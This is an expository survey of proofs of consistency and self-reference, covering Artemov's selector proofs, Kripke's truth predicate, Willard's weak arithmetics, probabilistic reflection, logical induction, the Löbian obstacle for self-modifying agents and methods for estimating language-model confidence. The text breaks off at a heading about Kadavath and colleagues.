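Any actual derivation in PA is finite, so it uses only finitely many axioms and formulas of limited complexity. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, a preprint of an article that appeared in a journal in 2025, builds a proof of PA's logical consistency on this fact. Write $C(x)$ for "$x$ does not code a PA-proof of $0 = 1$", so that $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ is $\forall x\,C(x)$. The procedure takes a number $d$ and produces a PA-proof of $C(d)$:

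1. Check whether $d$ codes a derivation in PA. If it does not, a finite calculation proves $C(d)$.
2. If it does, go through the lines and find a level $n$ that covers all of them.
3. Write out $\mathrm{Tr}_n$, and prove in PA that each axiom in the derivation satisfies it and that the rules of inference preserve it.
4. Conclude, line by line, that every formula in the derivation satisfies $\mathrm{Tr}_n$.
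5. Prove that $0 = 1$ does not satisfy $\mathrm{Tr}_n$. The derivation therefore does not end in $0 = 1$, which is what $C(d)$ states.

Cut elimination is unnecessary here because the procedure sets $n$ after receiving the derivation. The procedure, which Artemov calls a selector, is a computable function $s$ that turns the number $d$ into the code of a proof.

The remaining step is to prove in PA that the selector always works:

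$$\mathrm{PA} \vdash \forall x\,\mathrm{Prf}(s(x), \ulcorner C(x) \urcorner).$$

Here $\ulcorner C(x) \urcorner$ is the code of the sentence about the particular number $x$. PA can express this for all levels at once, even though it has no predicate $\mathrm{Tr}_n$ with a variable $n$, because the sentence refers only to the codes of these predicates and does not use the predicates themselves. A selector proof consists of a selector and the proof that it works.

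Grobner extends the method to ZF, the standard axioms of set theory, and to many other theories. His selector collects the axioms that a derivation uses and calls on a proof that this finite collection is consistent. (His sketch of that proof for PA lets the level of the truth predicate depend on the derivation. This cannot work inside a single sentence about all derivations, but cut elimination repairs it.)

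Artemov argues that mathematicians have always used selector proofs without naming them. One example is complete induction: if a property holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then it holds of every number. PA cannot express this for all properties in one sentence. Textbooks instead explain how to derive it for any given formula, and mathematicians accept this as a proof of the principle.

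*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) gives another example, Goodstein's theorem. PA cannot prove the theorem, but for each particular starting number it proves that the sequence reaches zero. It also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number.

### Why the single sentence does not follow

PA proves that, for every $x$, $C(x)$ has a proof. Deriving $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ from this would also require the principle that what PA proves is true.

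PA can take that step for any particular number $n$, because for every sentence $A$ it proves "if $n$ codes a proof of $A$, then $A$". If $n$ does code such a proof, PA proves $A$ by that proof. If it does not, a finite calculation refutes the "if" part. Gödel noticed this in 1938. It does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns "if *some* number codes a proof of $A$, then $A$". It also means that each sentence $C(n)$ already has an ordinary proof in PA, so selector proofs add no new theorems.

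To reach $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$, PA would have to take the step for all numbers at once, by proving

$$\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{Prov}(\ulcorner C(x) \urcorner) \rightarrow C(x)\bigr).$$

This is a reflection principle, and PA cannot prove it, since it would imply $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$. Adding a rule for inferring the universal sentence from a verified selector would produce a system stronger than PA, and the same question would arise about that system.

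*Non-Compact Proofs* (Artemov, 2025) describes the obstacle in terms of axioms. A selector proof is compact if PA can prove that all the selector's outputs are proofs in one finite part of PA. Gadsby used PA's reflection principles for its finite parts to show that a compact selector proof always leads to the universal sentence, so no selector proof of PA's logical consistency can be compact. Artemov's construction is not compact because Step 4 applies induction to formulas that contain $\mathrm{Tr}_n$, and derivations of unlimited complexity need ever stronger induction axioms.

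Another explanation uses models, which are structures in which the axioms hold. Some models of PA contain the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, plus extra elements larger than all of them. If PA is consistent, $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ fails in some of these models, because an extra element satisfies the formula "$x$ codes a proof of $0 = 1$". That element doesn't correspond to any derivation that a person or computer could write down. Every sentence $C(n)$ about an ordinary number $n$ still holds in these models.

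### Does this prove that PA is consistent?

In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), Artemov claims that "PA is consistent" is provably equivalent in PA to the series $C(0), C(1), C(2), \dots$ and not to $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$. In a 2026 survey, he concludes that the unprovability of consistency is "dead as a foundational barrier". He says this undercuts the Lucas–Penrose argument and removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and artificial intelligence.

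Soon after the first version appeared, the mathematician Timothy Chow objected that such constructions were long familiar and gave no new philosophical insight (Chow 2019, *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list). A few days later he turned to the argument from models, using the sentence "no three cubes of whole numbers add up to 42". At the time nobody knew whether it was true (two mathematicians found three such cubes later that year), so it could have been true of the ordinary numbers and still have failed in a model with extra elements. By Artemov's reasoning, the formal sentence would then have been stronger than the intended claim. If that were a good reason to reject a formal sentence, hardly any would express a claim of number theory.

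Chow's objection seems right about the extra elements. Artemov's better argument, in his survey, is that the usual reading of Gödel also relies on an informal judgement, namely that $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ expresses consistency and Rosser's provable substitute does not. But this shows only that both sides rely on such judgements, not that his is better.

A more serious difficulty is that PA can verify a much simpler selector, which Artemov himself describes. Given $x$, the selector checks whether $x$ codes a proof of $0 = 1$. If not, it outputs the calculation that shows this. If so, it outputs that proof followed by a derivation of $C(x)$, which exists because everything follows from a contradiction. Both outputs are correct PA-proofs of $C(x)$, but in the second case $C(x)$ is false. This selector needs no truth predicates and gives no reason to think that the second case never occurs.

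Gadsby's results make the problem exact. PA has a selector proof of the logical consistency of a theory $W$ if and only if PA proves $\mathrm{Con(PA)} \rightarrow \mathrm{Con}(W)$. When $W$ is PA itself, the condition is "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent". The mere existence of a selector proof therefore tells us nothing about whether PA is consistent. (Gadsby takes no side in the dispute.)

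The same result limits the method. PA has no selector proof for $\mathrm{PA} + \mathrm{Con(PA)}$, because that stronger system would then prove its own consistency sentence. Gadsby also shows that using selectors that produce proofs about other selectors does not remove this limit.

The simple selector also shows that "non-compact" describes what PA can prove. If PA is consistent, the second case never occurs, and all actual outputs are calculations in one weak, finite part of PA. The selector proof is non-compact only because PA cannot prove that the second case never occurs.

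Artemov agrees that the simple selector does not prove consistency. He requires both an informal mathematical argument that no derivation ends in $0 = 1$ and a formalisation certifying that the argument uses only PA's principles. The selector with truth predicates, unlike the simple one, comes from such an argument.

However, the formal half of Artemov's method also works for inconsistent systems. His 2024 preprint gives a version for any theory $T$ that extends PA. It joins all the lines of a derivation into one sentence, proves that sentence in $T$ by repeating the derivation, and then applies the truth predicate. If $T$ is PA with $0 = 1$ as an extra axiom, the selector still produces a $T$-proof that any given derivation does not end in $0 = 1$, even the one-line derivation that consists of the new axiom. The case for consistency therefore depends entirely on the informal argument, which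 fails for this $T$ because one of its axioms is false.

The philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck made a related argument on the same mailing list, that a weak fragment of PA proves, for every theory containing some basic arithmetic, that the theory proves each of its own sentences $C(n)$. This includes PA with $0 = 1$ added. Artemov (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, replied that Heck had examined a notion that Artemov himself had rejected. Heck (2019) answered that Artemov's proof was simply an informal proof of that notion. The exchange concerned the first version, *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). Artemov's later papers require an explicit selector where Heck's formulation has only "there is a proof", but the example of PA with $0 = 1$ shows that this change does not remove the problem.

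Artemov says that the proof reduces trust in infinitely many derivations to the checking of one finite certificate, which proves that $s(x)$ is always a PA-proof of $C(x)$. Gadsby notes that a far weaker theory than PA can prove a sentence of this kind, so someone who doubts PA may well accept it. But the sentence is true whether or not PA is consistent, since an inconsistent PA would also have proofs of every $C(x)$. To conclude that $C(x)$ is true, the doubter has to trust PA's proofs, which is exactly what they doubt. The informal argument does not help, because it relies on PA's axioms being true. Artemov largely concedes this when he writes that the value of such a proof "depends on how much trust we invest into $T$ itself".

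Artemov's conclusion about self-verifying machines is true only in a limited sense. A formal system can prove, for any derivation it produces, that the derivation does not end in a contradiction, and Gödel's theorem never prevented this. But a system that passes this test can still prove falsehoods. For example, PA with the false axiom $\neg\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ has a selector proof of its own consistency, although it also proves its own inconsistency. A theorem prover built on this system could verify each of its derivations in Artemov's sense and still give a wrong answer about its own consistency.

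### Kripke: one truth predicate, with gaps

In *Outline of a Theory of Truth* (1975), Saul Kripke kept a single truth predicate and gave up the assumption that every sentence is true or false. He added a predicate $T$ to a language, such as the language of arithmetic, and determined in stages which sentences $T$ applies to.

At stage 0, $T(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ has no value for any $S$, while sentences without $T$ are true or false as usual. If a sentence has no value, neither does its negation. "$A$ or $B$" is true if at least one part is true, even if the other has no value. "For all" is true if every instance is true and false if any instance is false. At each later stage, $T$ becomes true of the sentences that were true at the previous stage and false of those that were false. For example, $2 + 2 = 4$ is true at stage 0, $T(\ulcorner 2 + 2 = 4 \urcorner)$ becomes true at stage 1, and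 $T(\ulcorner T(\ulcorner 2 + 2 = 4 \urcorner) \urcorner)$ becomes true at stage 2.

After infinitely many stages, we combine the values assigned so far and continue. A sentence never loses or changes a value once it has one, and the language has only as many sentences as there are natural numbers, so eventually a stage assigns no new values. Kripke called this stage a fixed point. There, for every sentence $S$, $T(\ulcorner S \urcorner)$ and $S$ are both true, both false or both without a value.

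The liar sentence $L$ is $\neg T(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$. At stage 0, $T(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$ has no value, so neither does $L$. Therefore $T(\ulcorner L \urcorner)$ has no value at stage 1 either, and the same happens at every later stage. $L$ never gets a value, so the contradiction never arises.

Kripke's language can express PA's soundness in one sentence, which arithmetic alone cannot:

$$\forall x\,(\mathrm{Prov}(x) \rightarrow T(x)).$$

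If PA is sound, this sentence is true at the fixed point, because $T(x)$ is true for every number that codes a theorem of PA and $\mathrm{Prov}(x)$ is false for every other number.

However, the language cannot express the fact that some of its sentences have no truth value. $L$ is not true, because it has no value, but the sentence "$L$ is not true" is $L$ itself, so it has no value in the language. "Every sentence is either true or not true" has no value either. $L$ differs from the sentence about the self-judge's reply, which becomes false if the judge abstains. Stating truly that $L$ is not true requires a richer language, as Kripke accepted, so a hierarchy of languages returns.

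Kripke's construction also doesn't provide a way to check whether a sentence is true. Stage 0 already assigns every arithmetical sentence its truth value, which no computer program can do. A system needs axioms for Kripke's truth predicate to reason with it. Solomon Feferman gave such axioms, and adding them to PA makes it possible to prove that everything PA proves is true. But the enlarged system is still effectively axiomatised and contains arithmetic, so Gödel's second theorem applies to it too.

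### Willard: weaker arithmetic that proves its own consistency

Dan Willard kept ordinary truth values and the single sentence asserting a system's consistency, but weakened arithmetic until Gödel's second theorem no longer applied. The theories in his *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles* (2001) replace addition and multiplication as basic operations with subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than the ones they start from.

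Such a theory can still talk about sums and products. It expresses $x + y = z$, for instance, by saying that $z$ is at least $x$ and $z - x = y$. It can prove that a product doesn't depend on the order of its factors, provided that the product exists. What it cannot prove is that any two numbers *have* a product:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\exists z\;(x \times y = z).$$

This matters because Gödel's argument requires a theory to show that certain proofs about proofs exist, and their codes are very large numbers. Starting from 2, squaring $n$ times gives a number with about $2^n$ binary digits, while doubling $n$ times gives one with only about $n$. A theory that cannot prove that any two numbers have a product cannot prove that numbers as large as the argument needs exist.

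How much arithmetic a theory must omit to prove its own consistency depends on which proofs the consistency claim covers. Willard's theories can prove that no proof restricted in its use of intermediate results ends in a contradiction, provided they don't guarantee that any two numbers have a product. To prove the same of ordinary proofs, which may use intermediate results freely, they must also omit the guarantee that any two numbers have a sum.

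Willard's weak theories prove their own consistency directly, because it is one of their axioms. This axiom uses self-reference to state that no proof from the theory's axioms, including this one, ends in $0 = 1$. Adding such an axiom to PA would make it inconsistent, by Gödel's second theorem, but Willard showed that his theories stay consistent with it. His argument uses mathematics stronger than the theories themselves, so a person who doubts one of them would have to trust something stronger first.

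## Can a system that reasons in probabilities trust its own beliefs?

A formal system either proves a sentence or does not. A system that reasons in probabilities can assign a 90% probability to a sentence it cannot prove, and it can also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities. This lets it avoid the contradictions behind Tarski's and Gödel's theorems, but it cannot know those probabilities exactly. The same difficulty arises in forecasting whenever the outcome depends on the forecast.

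### When the outcome depends on the forecast

Suppose a forecaster announces a chance of rain every morning, and it rains whenever the forecast is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast then misses by at least 50 percentage points, so the forecaster can't be calibrated, whatever numbers they choose.

David Oakes proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985) that no deterministic forecasting method is calibrated on every sequence of outcomes. Philip Dawid gave the rain example in a comment on the paper. A deterministic method computes each forecast from past outcomes, so there is always a possible sequence on which it fails, even if the weather doesn't react to forecasts.

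Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing forecasts partly at random. The weather may depend on everything that happened before and on the odds the forecaster uses to pick a forecast, but not on the result of today's draw. Under that condition, some randomised methods get as close to perfect calibration as one likes in the long run, whatever the weather.

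A simpler method that Foster published a year later shows why. The forecaster divides the scale from 0% to 100% into ten equal intervals and always forecasts the midpoint of one of them. An interval has a surplus if the share of rainy days among the days it was used is above its upper end, and a shortfall if that share is below its lower end. If some interval has neither, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, since the lowest interval can't have a shortfall and the highest can't have a surplus, some interval with a surplus must lie directly below one with a shortfall. The forecaster chooses randomly between these two.

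For example, suppose it rained on 18 of the 30 days with a forecast of 45%, a surplus of 3 over the 15 days expected at 50%, and on 9 of the 20 days with a forecast of 55%, a shortfall of 1 from the 10 expected at 50%. The forecaster now picks 45% with probability 1/4 and 55% with probability 3/4. If it rains, there is a 1/4 chance that the surplus of 3 grows by half a day and a 3/4 chance that the shortfall of 1 shrinks by half a day. In the sum of the squared errors, these effects cancel on average because $3 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 1 \times \tfrac{3}{4}$, leaving a remainder of at most 1 per day. They also cancel if it stays dry. With $m$ intervals, the expected average error after $T$ days, beyond the width of the intervals, is therefore at most $\sqrt{m/T}$. For ten intervals and 10,000 days, this is about three percentage points.

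The method uses no knowledge of the weather at all, so calibration by itself is weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything.

Randomising also fails if the outcome depends on the number drawn. If it rains exactly when the *announced* forecast is below 50%, the forecaster misses by at least 50 points again. A sentence about a system's own probabilities can create this situation, because the sentence can refer to the probability the system gives it.

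### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that a system can give probabilities to such sentences without contradiction. Their result came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem, since a language can contain a symbol for its own probabilities even though it cannot contain its own truth predicate.

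Write $\mathbb{P}(\varphi)$ for the probability that the system actually gives to a sentence $\varphi$, and $P$ for the symbol with which its language refers to these probabilities. The probabilities must be coherent. This means that they are a weighted average over all the ways of settling every sentence as true or false without contradicting the axioms or each other. Coherent probabilities give every theorem probability 1. The probabilistic reflection principle adds that, for all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

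$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\bigl(a < P(\ulcorner \varphi \urcorner) < b\bigr) = 1.$$

If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between $a$ and $b$, the system is certain that it does.

Let $S$ be the sentence "you give this a probability below 30%". The diagonal lemma implies that such a sentence exists, with $S \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner S \urcorner) < 0.3$.

1. Suppose $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is below 0.3. By the principle, the system is certain of this. It is therefore certain of $S$, so $\mathbb{P}(S) = 1$, which is a contradiction.
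2. Suppose $\mathbb{P}(S)$ is above 0.3. The system is certain of this too, so it is certain that $S$ is false and $\mathbb{P}(S) = 0$, which is again a contradiction.
3. So $\mathbb{P}(S) = 0.3$.

The system is certain that its probability for $S$ lies between 0.299 and 0.301, and likewise for any narrower interval around 0.3, but it isn't certain that the probability is exactly 0.3. Since $S$ is equivalent to "the probability of $S$ is below 0.3", the system gives a 30% chance to that probability being slightly below 0.3 and a 70% chance to its being 0.3 or slightly above. "Slightly" means by less than any ordinary positive fraction. Such differences exist only in models that contain elements besides the ordinary numbers, like the models of PA in which $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ fails.

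The principle works in only one direction. It cannot also require that everything the system is certain of about its own probabilities be true. Consider a sentence $G$ for which $G \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner G \urcorner) < 1$. If $\mathbb{P}(G)$ were below 1, the principle would make the system certain of that, and therefore certain of $G$, which is a contradiction. So $\mathbb{P}(G)$ must equal 1. The system is then certain that it gives $G$ a probability below 1, which is false, though only by an infinitely small amount.

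### Why such probabilities exist

The goal of the proof is to find a probability assignment that correctly describes itself. For any coherent assignment $\mathbb{Q}$, we can list every true statement about it of the form "the probability of $\varphi$ is between $a$ and $b$", and then collect all the coherent assignments that are certain of everything on the list. If $\mathbb{Q}$ is in this collection, it satisfies the reflection principle.

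The example of $S$ shows why there must be such a $\mathbb{Q}$. If $\mathbb{Q}$ gives $S$ a probability below 0.3, every assignment that gives the whole list probability 1 also gives $S$ probability 1. If $\mathbb{Q}$ gives $S$ a probability above 0.3, they all give it probability 0. At exactly 0.3, the list contains only statements such as "between 0.299 and 0.301", which don't settle which side of 0.3 the probability is on, so these assignments can give $S$ any probability from 0 to 1. On a graph with $\mathbb{Q}$'s probability for $S$ on the horizontal axis and the probabilities these assignments can give $S$ on the vertical axis, a vertical line at 0.3 joins the levels at 0 and 1. The diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal, has to cross that line.

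Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this to all sentences at once. It requires that the collections are never empty, that a mixture of two members is also a member, and that membership survives taking limits. The last condition holds because the intervals are open, and would fail with statements of exact probability. If the assignments $\mathbb{Q}_1, \mathbb{Q}_2, \dots$ approach $\mathbb{Q}$, and $\mathbb{Q}$ gives a sentence a probability strictly between $a$ and $b$, then from some point on every $\mathbb{Q}_n$ also gives it a probability between $a$ and $b$.

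### What the principle does not provide

Kakutani's theorem proves that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to find it. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution* explains that no program can compute a coherent assignment over PA, with or without reflection. Given such a program, one could calculate any sentence's probability more and more precisely until ruling out either 0 or 1. This would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no program can do.

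The same post constructs the next best option, an assignment that a program could compute if it could also find out whether any given program eventually stops. An ordinary program can therefore output guesses that eventually settle on the right probability, but nobody can tell in general when they have settled. To stop the underlying theory from ruling out any behaviour of the assignment, the construction searches for a proof that the assignment does not behave in a certain way and, if it finds one, makes the assignment behave that way. A consistent theory therefore contains no such proof, but it also can prove almost nothing about the assignment. The post concedes that this weakens the main use such an assignment could have for an agent that reasons about itself.

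A second limit resembles Gödel's second theorem. According to *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a system that satisfies the reflection principle cannot be certain that it does. If it were certain of the principle (and of the coherence of its probabilities), it could repeat step 1 above and become certain that its probability for $S$ is not below 0.3. It would then be certain that $S$ is false and give it probability 0, but the principle requires that probability to be 0.3.

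Expectation reflection is a weaker principle that avoids this limit. It requires only that the system's average estimate of its own estimate is right:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[E[\ulcorner X \urcorner]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[X],$$

where $X$ is a quantity with known bounds, $\mathbb{E}$ is the system's actual expectation and $E$ is the symbol for it. A probability is the special case in which $X$ is 1 if a sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Overestimates and underestimates may cancel. As far as the sentence $S$ is concerned, a system could give it 50% while considering it equally likely that it gives it 20% or 80%. A fixed-point argument posted in 2015, not yet vetted at the time, shows that some assignments satisfy expectation reflection and are certain that they do. The system can endorse its own principle, but the principle guarantees much less.

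Kripke's approach, which leaves some sentences without a truth value, also has a probabilistic version. *How to express self-referential probability* gives some self-referential sentences bounds instead of a single probability, and the bounds can be as wide as 0 to 1. MIRI objected that Kripke's original construction leaves many useful sentences about the system itself undefined, along with the paradoxical ones.

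### Prices that nobody can exploit

Coherent probabilities are also unrealistic because they leave no room for uncertainty about mathematics. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of $1 + 1 = 2$, even if nobody has calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that improves its probabilities the longer it runs.

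They treat probabilities as prices. On day $n$ the system offers to buy or sell shares in any sentence $\varphi$ at the price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$, and a share is worth \$1 if $\varphi$ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover publishes proofs. For example, by day $n$ it might have published every theorem with a PA proof of at most $n$ characters. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares based on the prices so far. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day $n$ grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

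A trader exploits the prices if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Its holdings have one possible value for each assignment of truth values that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. If the price of "$1 + 1 = 2$" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited amount until the proof appeared and gaining 50 cents a day afterwards. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody ever proves. If PA proves "$\varphi$ or $\psi$" but neither one alone, ten shares of each cost \$5 at prices of 20 and 30 cents but are together worth at least \$10.

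A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits. Garrabrant and colleagues construct one as follows.

1. List all efficient traders and give each of them a budget.
2. Each day, combine the trades of those considered so far into one large trader, with smaller weights for traders further down the list. If any trader on the list could exploit the prices, the large trader could too.
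3. Set the day's prices so that the large trader gains at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, whatever turns out to be true. Its total gain then never exceeds \$1, so it does not exploit the prices, and neither does anyone on the list.

Step 3 requires a fixed point because the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. A fixed point exists because traders must react continuously, so a tiny change in price can cause only a tiny change in what they buy. A program can find the prices by brute force because only finitely many sentences matter on any one day and an approximate solution is enough.

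### What a logical inductor knows about itself

**Calibration.** Take a sequence of sentences that an efficient program can write down and that the axioms eventually settle, and look at those priced near 80%. If the proportion of true ones among them converges, it converges to about 80%. More generally, let $t_i$ be 1 if the sentence $\varphi_i$ is true and 0 if it is false, and let the weights $w_i$, between 0 and 1, select part of the sequence. The average bias on that part is

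$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,(\mathbb{P}_i(\varphi_i) - t_i)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i}.$$

If the weights are efficiently computable, vary continuously with the prices and add up to infinity, this average comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, so if it converges, its limit is zero.

The condition about convergence is necessary. Suppose the sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of π is even. A probability of 50% is right for each group in advance, but after a billion true sentences in a row, it is far below the share of sentences that were true. If the inductor can learn whether earlier sentences were true before assigning a probability to the next one, the bias goes to zero without this condition.

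**Current beliefs.** The inductor can assign probabilities to statements of the form "my current probability for $\varphi_n$ is between $a$ and $b$". As $n$ grows, its probability for such a statement approaches 1 if its probability for $\varphi_n$ is inside the interval by more than a small margin, and 0 if it is outside by more than that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero over time. This is an approximate version of the reflection principle, and unlike the original, it holds for a computable system.

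Let $\chi_n$ be the sentence "the price of $\chi_n$ on day $n$ is below 80 cents". If the price were clearly below 80 cents, traders would buy a share that was certain to pay out, and if it were clearly above, they would sell. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices approach 80 cents as $n$ grows, staying so close that no efficient trader can predict which side they will be on.

This is the rain problem again, and the inductor is deterministic, so Oakes's theorem applies to it. If the threshold is 50 cents instead of 80, somebody who later calculated the exact prices could sort the sentences into those priced below 50 cents, which are all true, and the rest, which are all false. The calibration theorem doesn't contradict this, because it covers only tests whose weights vary continuously with the price, and such weights cannot separate the two groups so sharply.

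Unlike a self-judge that must answer "yes" or "no", the inductor avoids a definite error on such sentences, but we can't tell from a probability near 50% which of them are true.

**Future beliefs.** Today's price of a sentence approximately equals the price that the inductor expects it to have on a given later day. If it expected the price to rise, a trader could buy now and sell later. The inductor also trusts its later judgement in a stronger sense. Roughly,

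$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\bigl(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\bigr) \gtrsim p.$$

For example, if the inductor assumes that it will later be more than 95% sure of $\varphi$, then under that assumption it is now at least about 95% sure of $\varphi$, even if it otherwise considers $\varphi$ unlikely. The exact theorem replaces the sharp cutoff "greater than $p$" with a gradual threshold, because a sharp cutoff would make the theorem false for sentences such as "the inductor's later probability for this sentence is below 50%". If the later probability is assumed to be 50% or more, that sentence is certainly false, so the inductor is right not to adopt its later probability.

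**The consistency of PA.** If PA is consistent, an inductor built on PA also learns to trust it. For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day $n$ that PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most $f(n)$ symbols approaches 1. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until somebody found a contradiction would do this too. But if an efficient program lists a sequence of *inconsistent* theories, the inductor learns to reject them, possibly long before anyone could find the contradictions.

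However, the inductor's probability for the general sentence $\mathrm{Con(PA)}$ converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because PA neither proves nor refutes it. The individual cases therefore still differ from the general sentence, but the inductor can have high confidence where PA has no proof.

### What "in the limit" leaves out

All these theorems describe what happens as $n$ goes to infinity, and none bounds the error on a particular day. One can replace the prices of the first billion days with arbitrary numbers, and the result is still a logical inductor.

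No program can compute a general bound on how long prices take to converge. Suppose one could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of \$1 if the sentence is provable. Then one could decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether the price is ever too low after the calculated day. If the sentence is provable, the search finds a proof. If it is not, its price settles below \$1 and eventually violates the bound for some margin. Since no program can decide provability in PA, no such program exists. Foster's forecaster has a known error rate, but it only has to be calibrated, and it learns the outcome every day.

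The theorems also concern sequences of sentences, not single sentences. Whether the inductor correctly estimates one of its own probabilities on a given day depends on whether it has already learned the relevant pattern. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use, and compare them to other ideal methods of prediction, whose value lies in suggesting practical ones.

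The theorems don't transfer to a language model that states its confidence in words, because nothing in its training guarantees that no efficient trader could exploit its answers. A user who gets an answer with 80% confidence from such a model needs to know how often its current 80% answers are correct, which only measurements can show.

### Can an agent trust its successor?

An agent that can rewrite its own program, or build a better one, has to decide whether to trust the result. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Suppose the agent acts only when it can prove in a formal system $T$ that the action is safe, and that its successor will follow the same rule with a system $T'$. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, especially if the successor is meant to find proofs that the agent itself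 could not find. It therefore needs a general guarantee for every action $a$:

$$T \vdash \mathrm{Prov}_{T'}(\ulcorner a \text{ is safe} \urcorner) \rightarrow a \text{ is safe}.$$

If $T'$ is the same system as $T$, this is a reflection principle for $T$. By Löb's theorem, $T$ can prove it only for actions that it can already prove safe, so it doesn't help with any others. The agent can get a general guarantee if $T'$ is weaker. For instance, let $T_1$ be PA plus the reflection principle for PA, let $T_2$ be $T_1$ plus the reflection principle for $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_3$ can accept a successor that uses $T_2$, which can accept one that uses $T_1$, which can accept one that uses PA. After three generations the extra strength is gone, and the next successor has to use something weaker than PA. An agent that demands proof of its successors' soundness therefore has to accept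 ever weaker reasoning, a problem called the Löbian obstacle.

The probabilistic reflection principle does not remove the obstacle. It concerns whether a system has accurate beliefs about its own probabilities, but an agent choosing a successor needs to determine whether the successor's conclusions are true. A system can be right about its own probabilities and still assign a high probability to a false claim. When the principle appeared, nobody had shown how an agent could use it to accept an equally strong successor, and the probability assignments it describes are not computable.

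Logical induction comes closer to giving the agent what it needs, which is trust in its future beliefs. An inductor can defer to a later version of itself that has run for longer and processed more proofs, without that version having to use weaker axioms. On the assumption that it will later give a sentence a high probability, the inductor gives that sentence a high probability now. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the inductor never assumes that whatever it comes to believe is true.

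Several gaps remain. The theorem compares one inductor with itself at a later time, not with a newly designed successor. Logical inductors also don't choose actions, and an agent that acts on its probabilities can affect whether its predictions come true, as in the rain example. High confidence in each conclusion doesn't guarantee safety over a long run, because small chances of error accumulate.

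An agent that tolerates some risk does not have to choose a weaker successor. But to decide whether the risk is acceptable, the agent has to know how large the risk is when it hands over control, and the theorems about logical inductors do not provide that number.

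## How well do language models predict whether their answers are right?

In studies, even a single language model can range from worse than chance to quite good at predicting whether its answers are right, depending on the questions and how researchers measure its confidence.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence level

The cheapest method uses the probabilities with which the model generated the answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, one can add up the logarithms of the token probabilities or take their average:

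$$s_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}), \qquad s_{\text{avg}} = \frac{s_{\text{sum}}}{T}.$$

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sum of their log probabilities corresponds to the product of the probabilities, 0.36, and the average corresponds to the cube root of that product, about 0.71. The sum favors short answers because adding a token can never raise it. For a multiple-choice question, one can score every option and rescale the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The confidence is then the highest of these probabilities.

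P(True) requires a second call to the model, but it does not depend on how many ways there are to word a claim.

Verbalised confidence, where a model states how confident it is in its answer, requires only one call to the model and works even when a company doesn't disclose token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that early chat models mostly stated multiples of five between 80% and 100%, perhaps imitating how people write about confidence.

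The remaining method relies on output consistency. In the example with the third president, the most common answer accounts for two of the five samples, so the agreement is 40%. But a simple count treats "Jefferson" and "Thomas Jefferson" as different answers. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to deal with this. It works as follows:

1. Sample $N$ answers to the question.
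2. Group the answers that mean the same thing.
3. Let $p_k$ be the share of answers in group $k$, and calculate the entropy $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$. This is 0 if all answers are in one group and $\log_2 N$ if each is in a group of its own.
4. If a confidence between 0 and 1 is needed, use $1 - H/\log_2 N$.

Suppose the five samples are "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson", "President Jefferson", "It was Jefferson" and "James Monroe". As strings of characters they all differ, so the confidence would be 0. Four of them have the same meaning, so grouping them by meaning gives an entropy of 0.72 and a confidence of about 0.69. The judge that groups the answers, often another language model, can make mistakes.

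### What Kadavath and colleagues found

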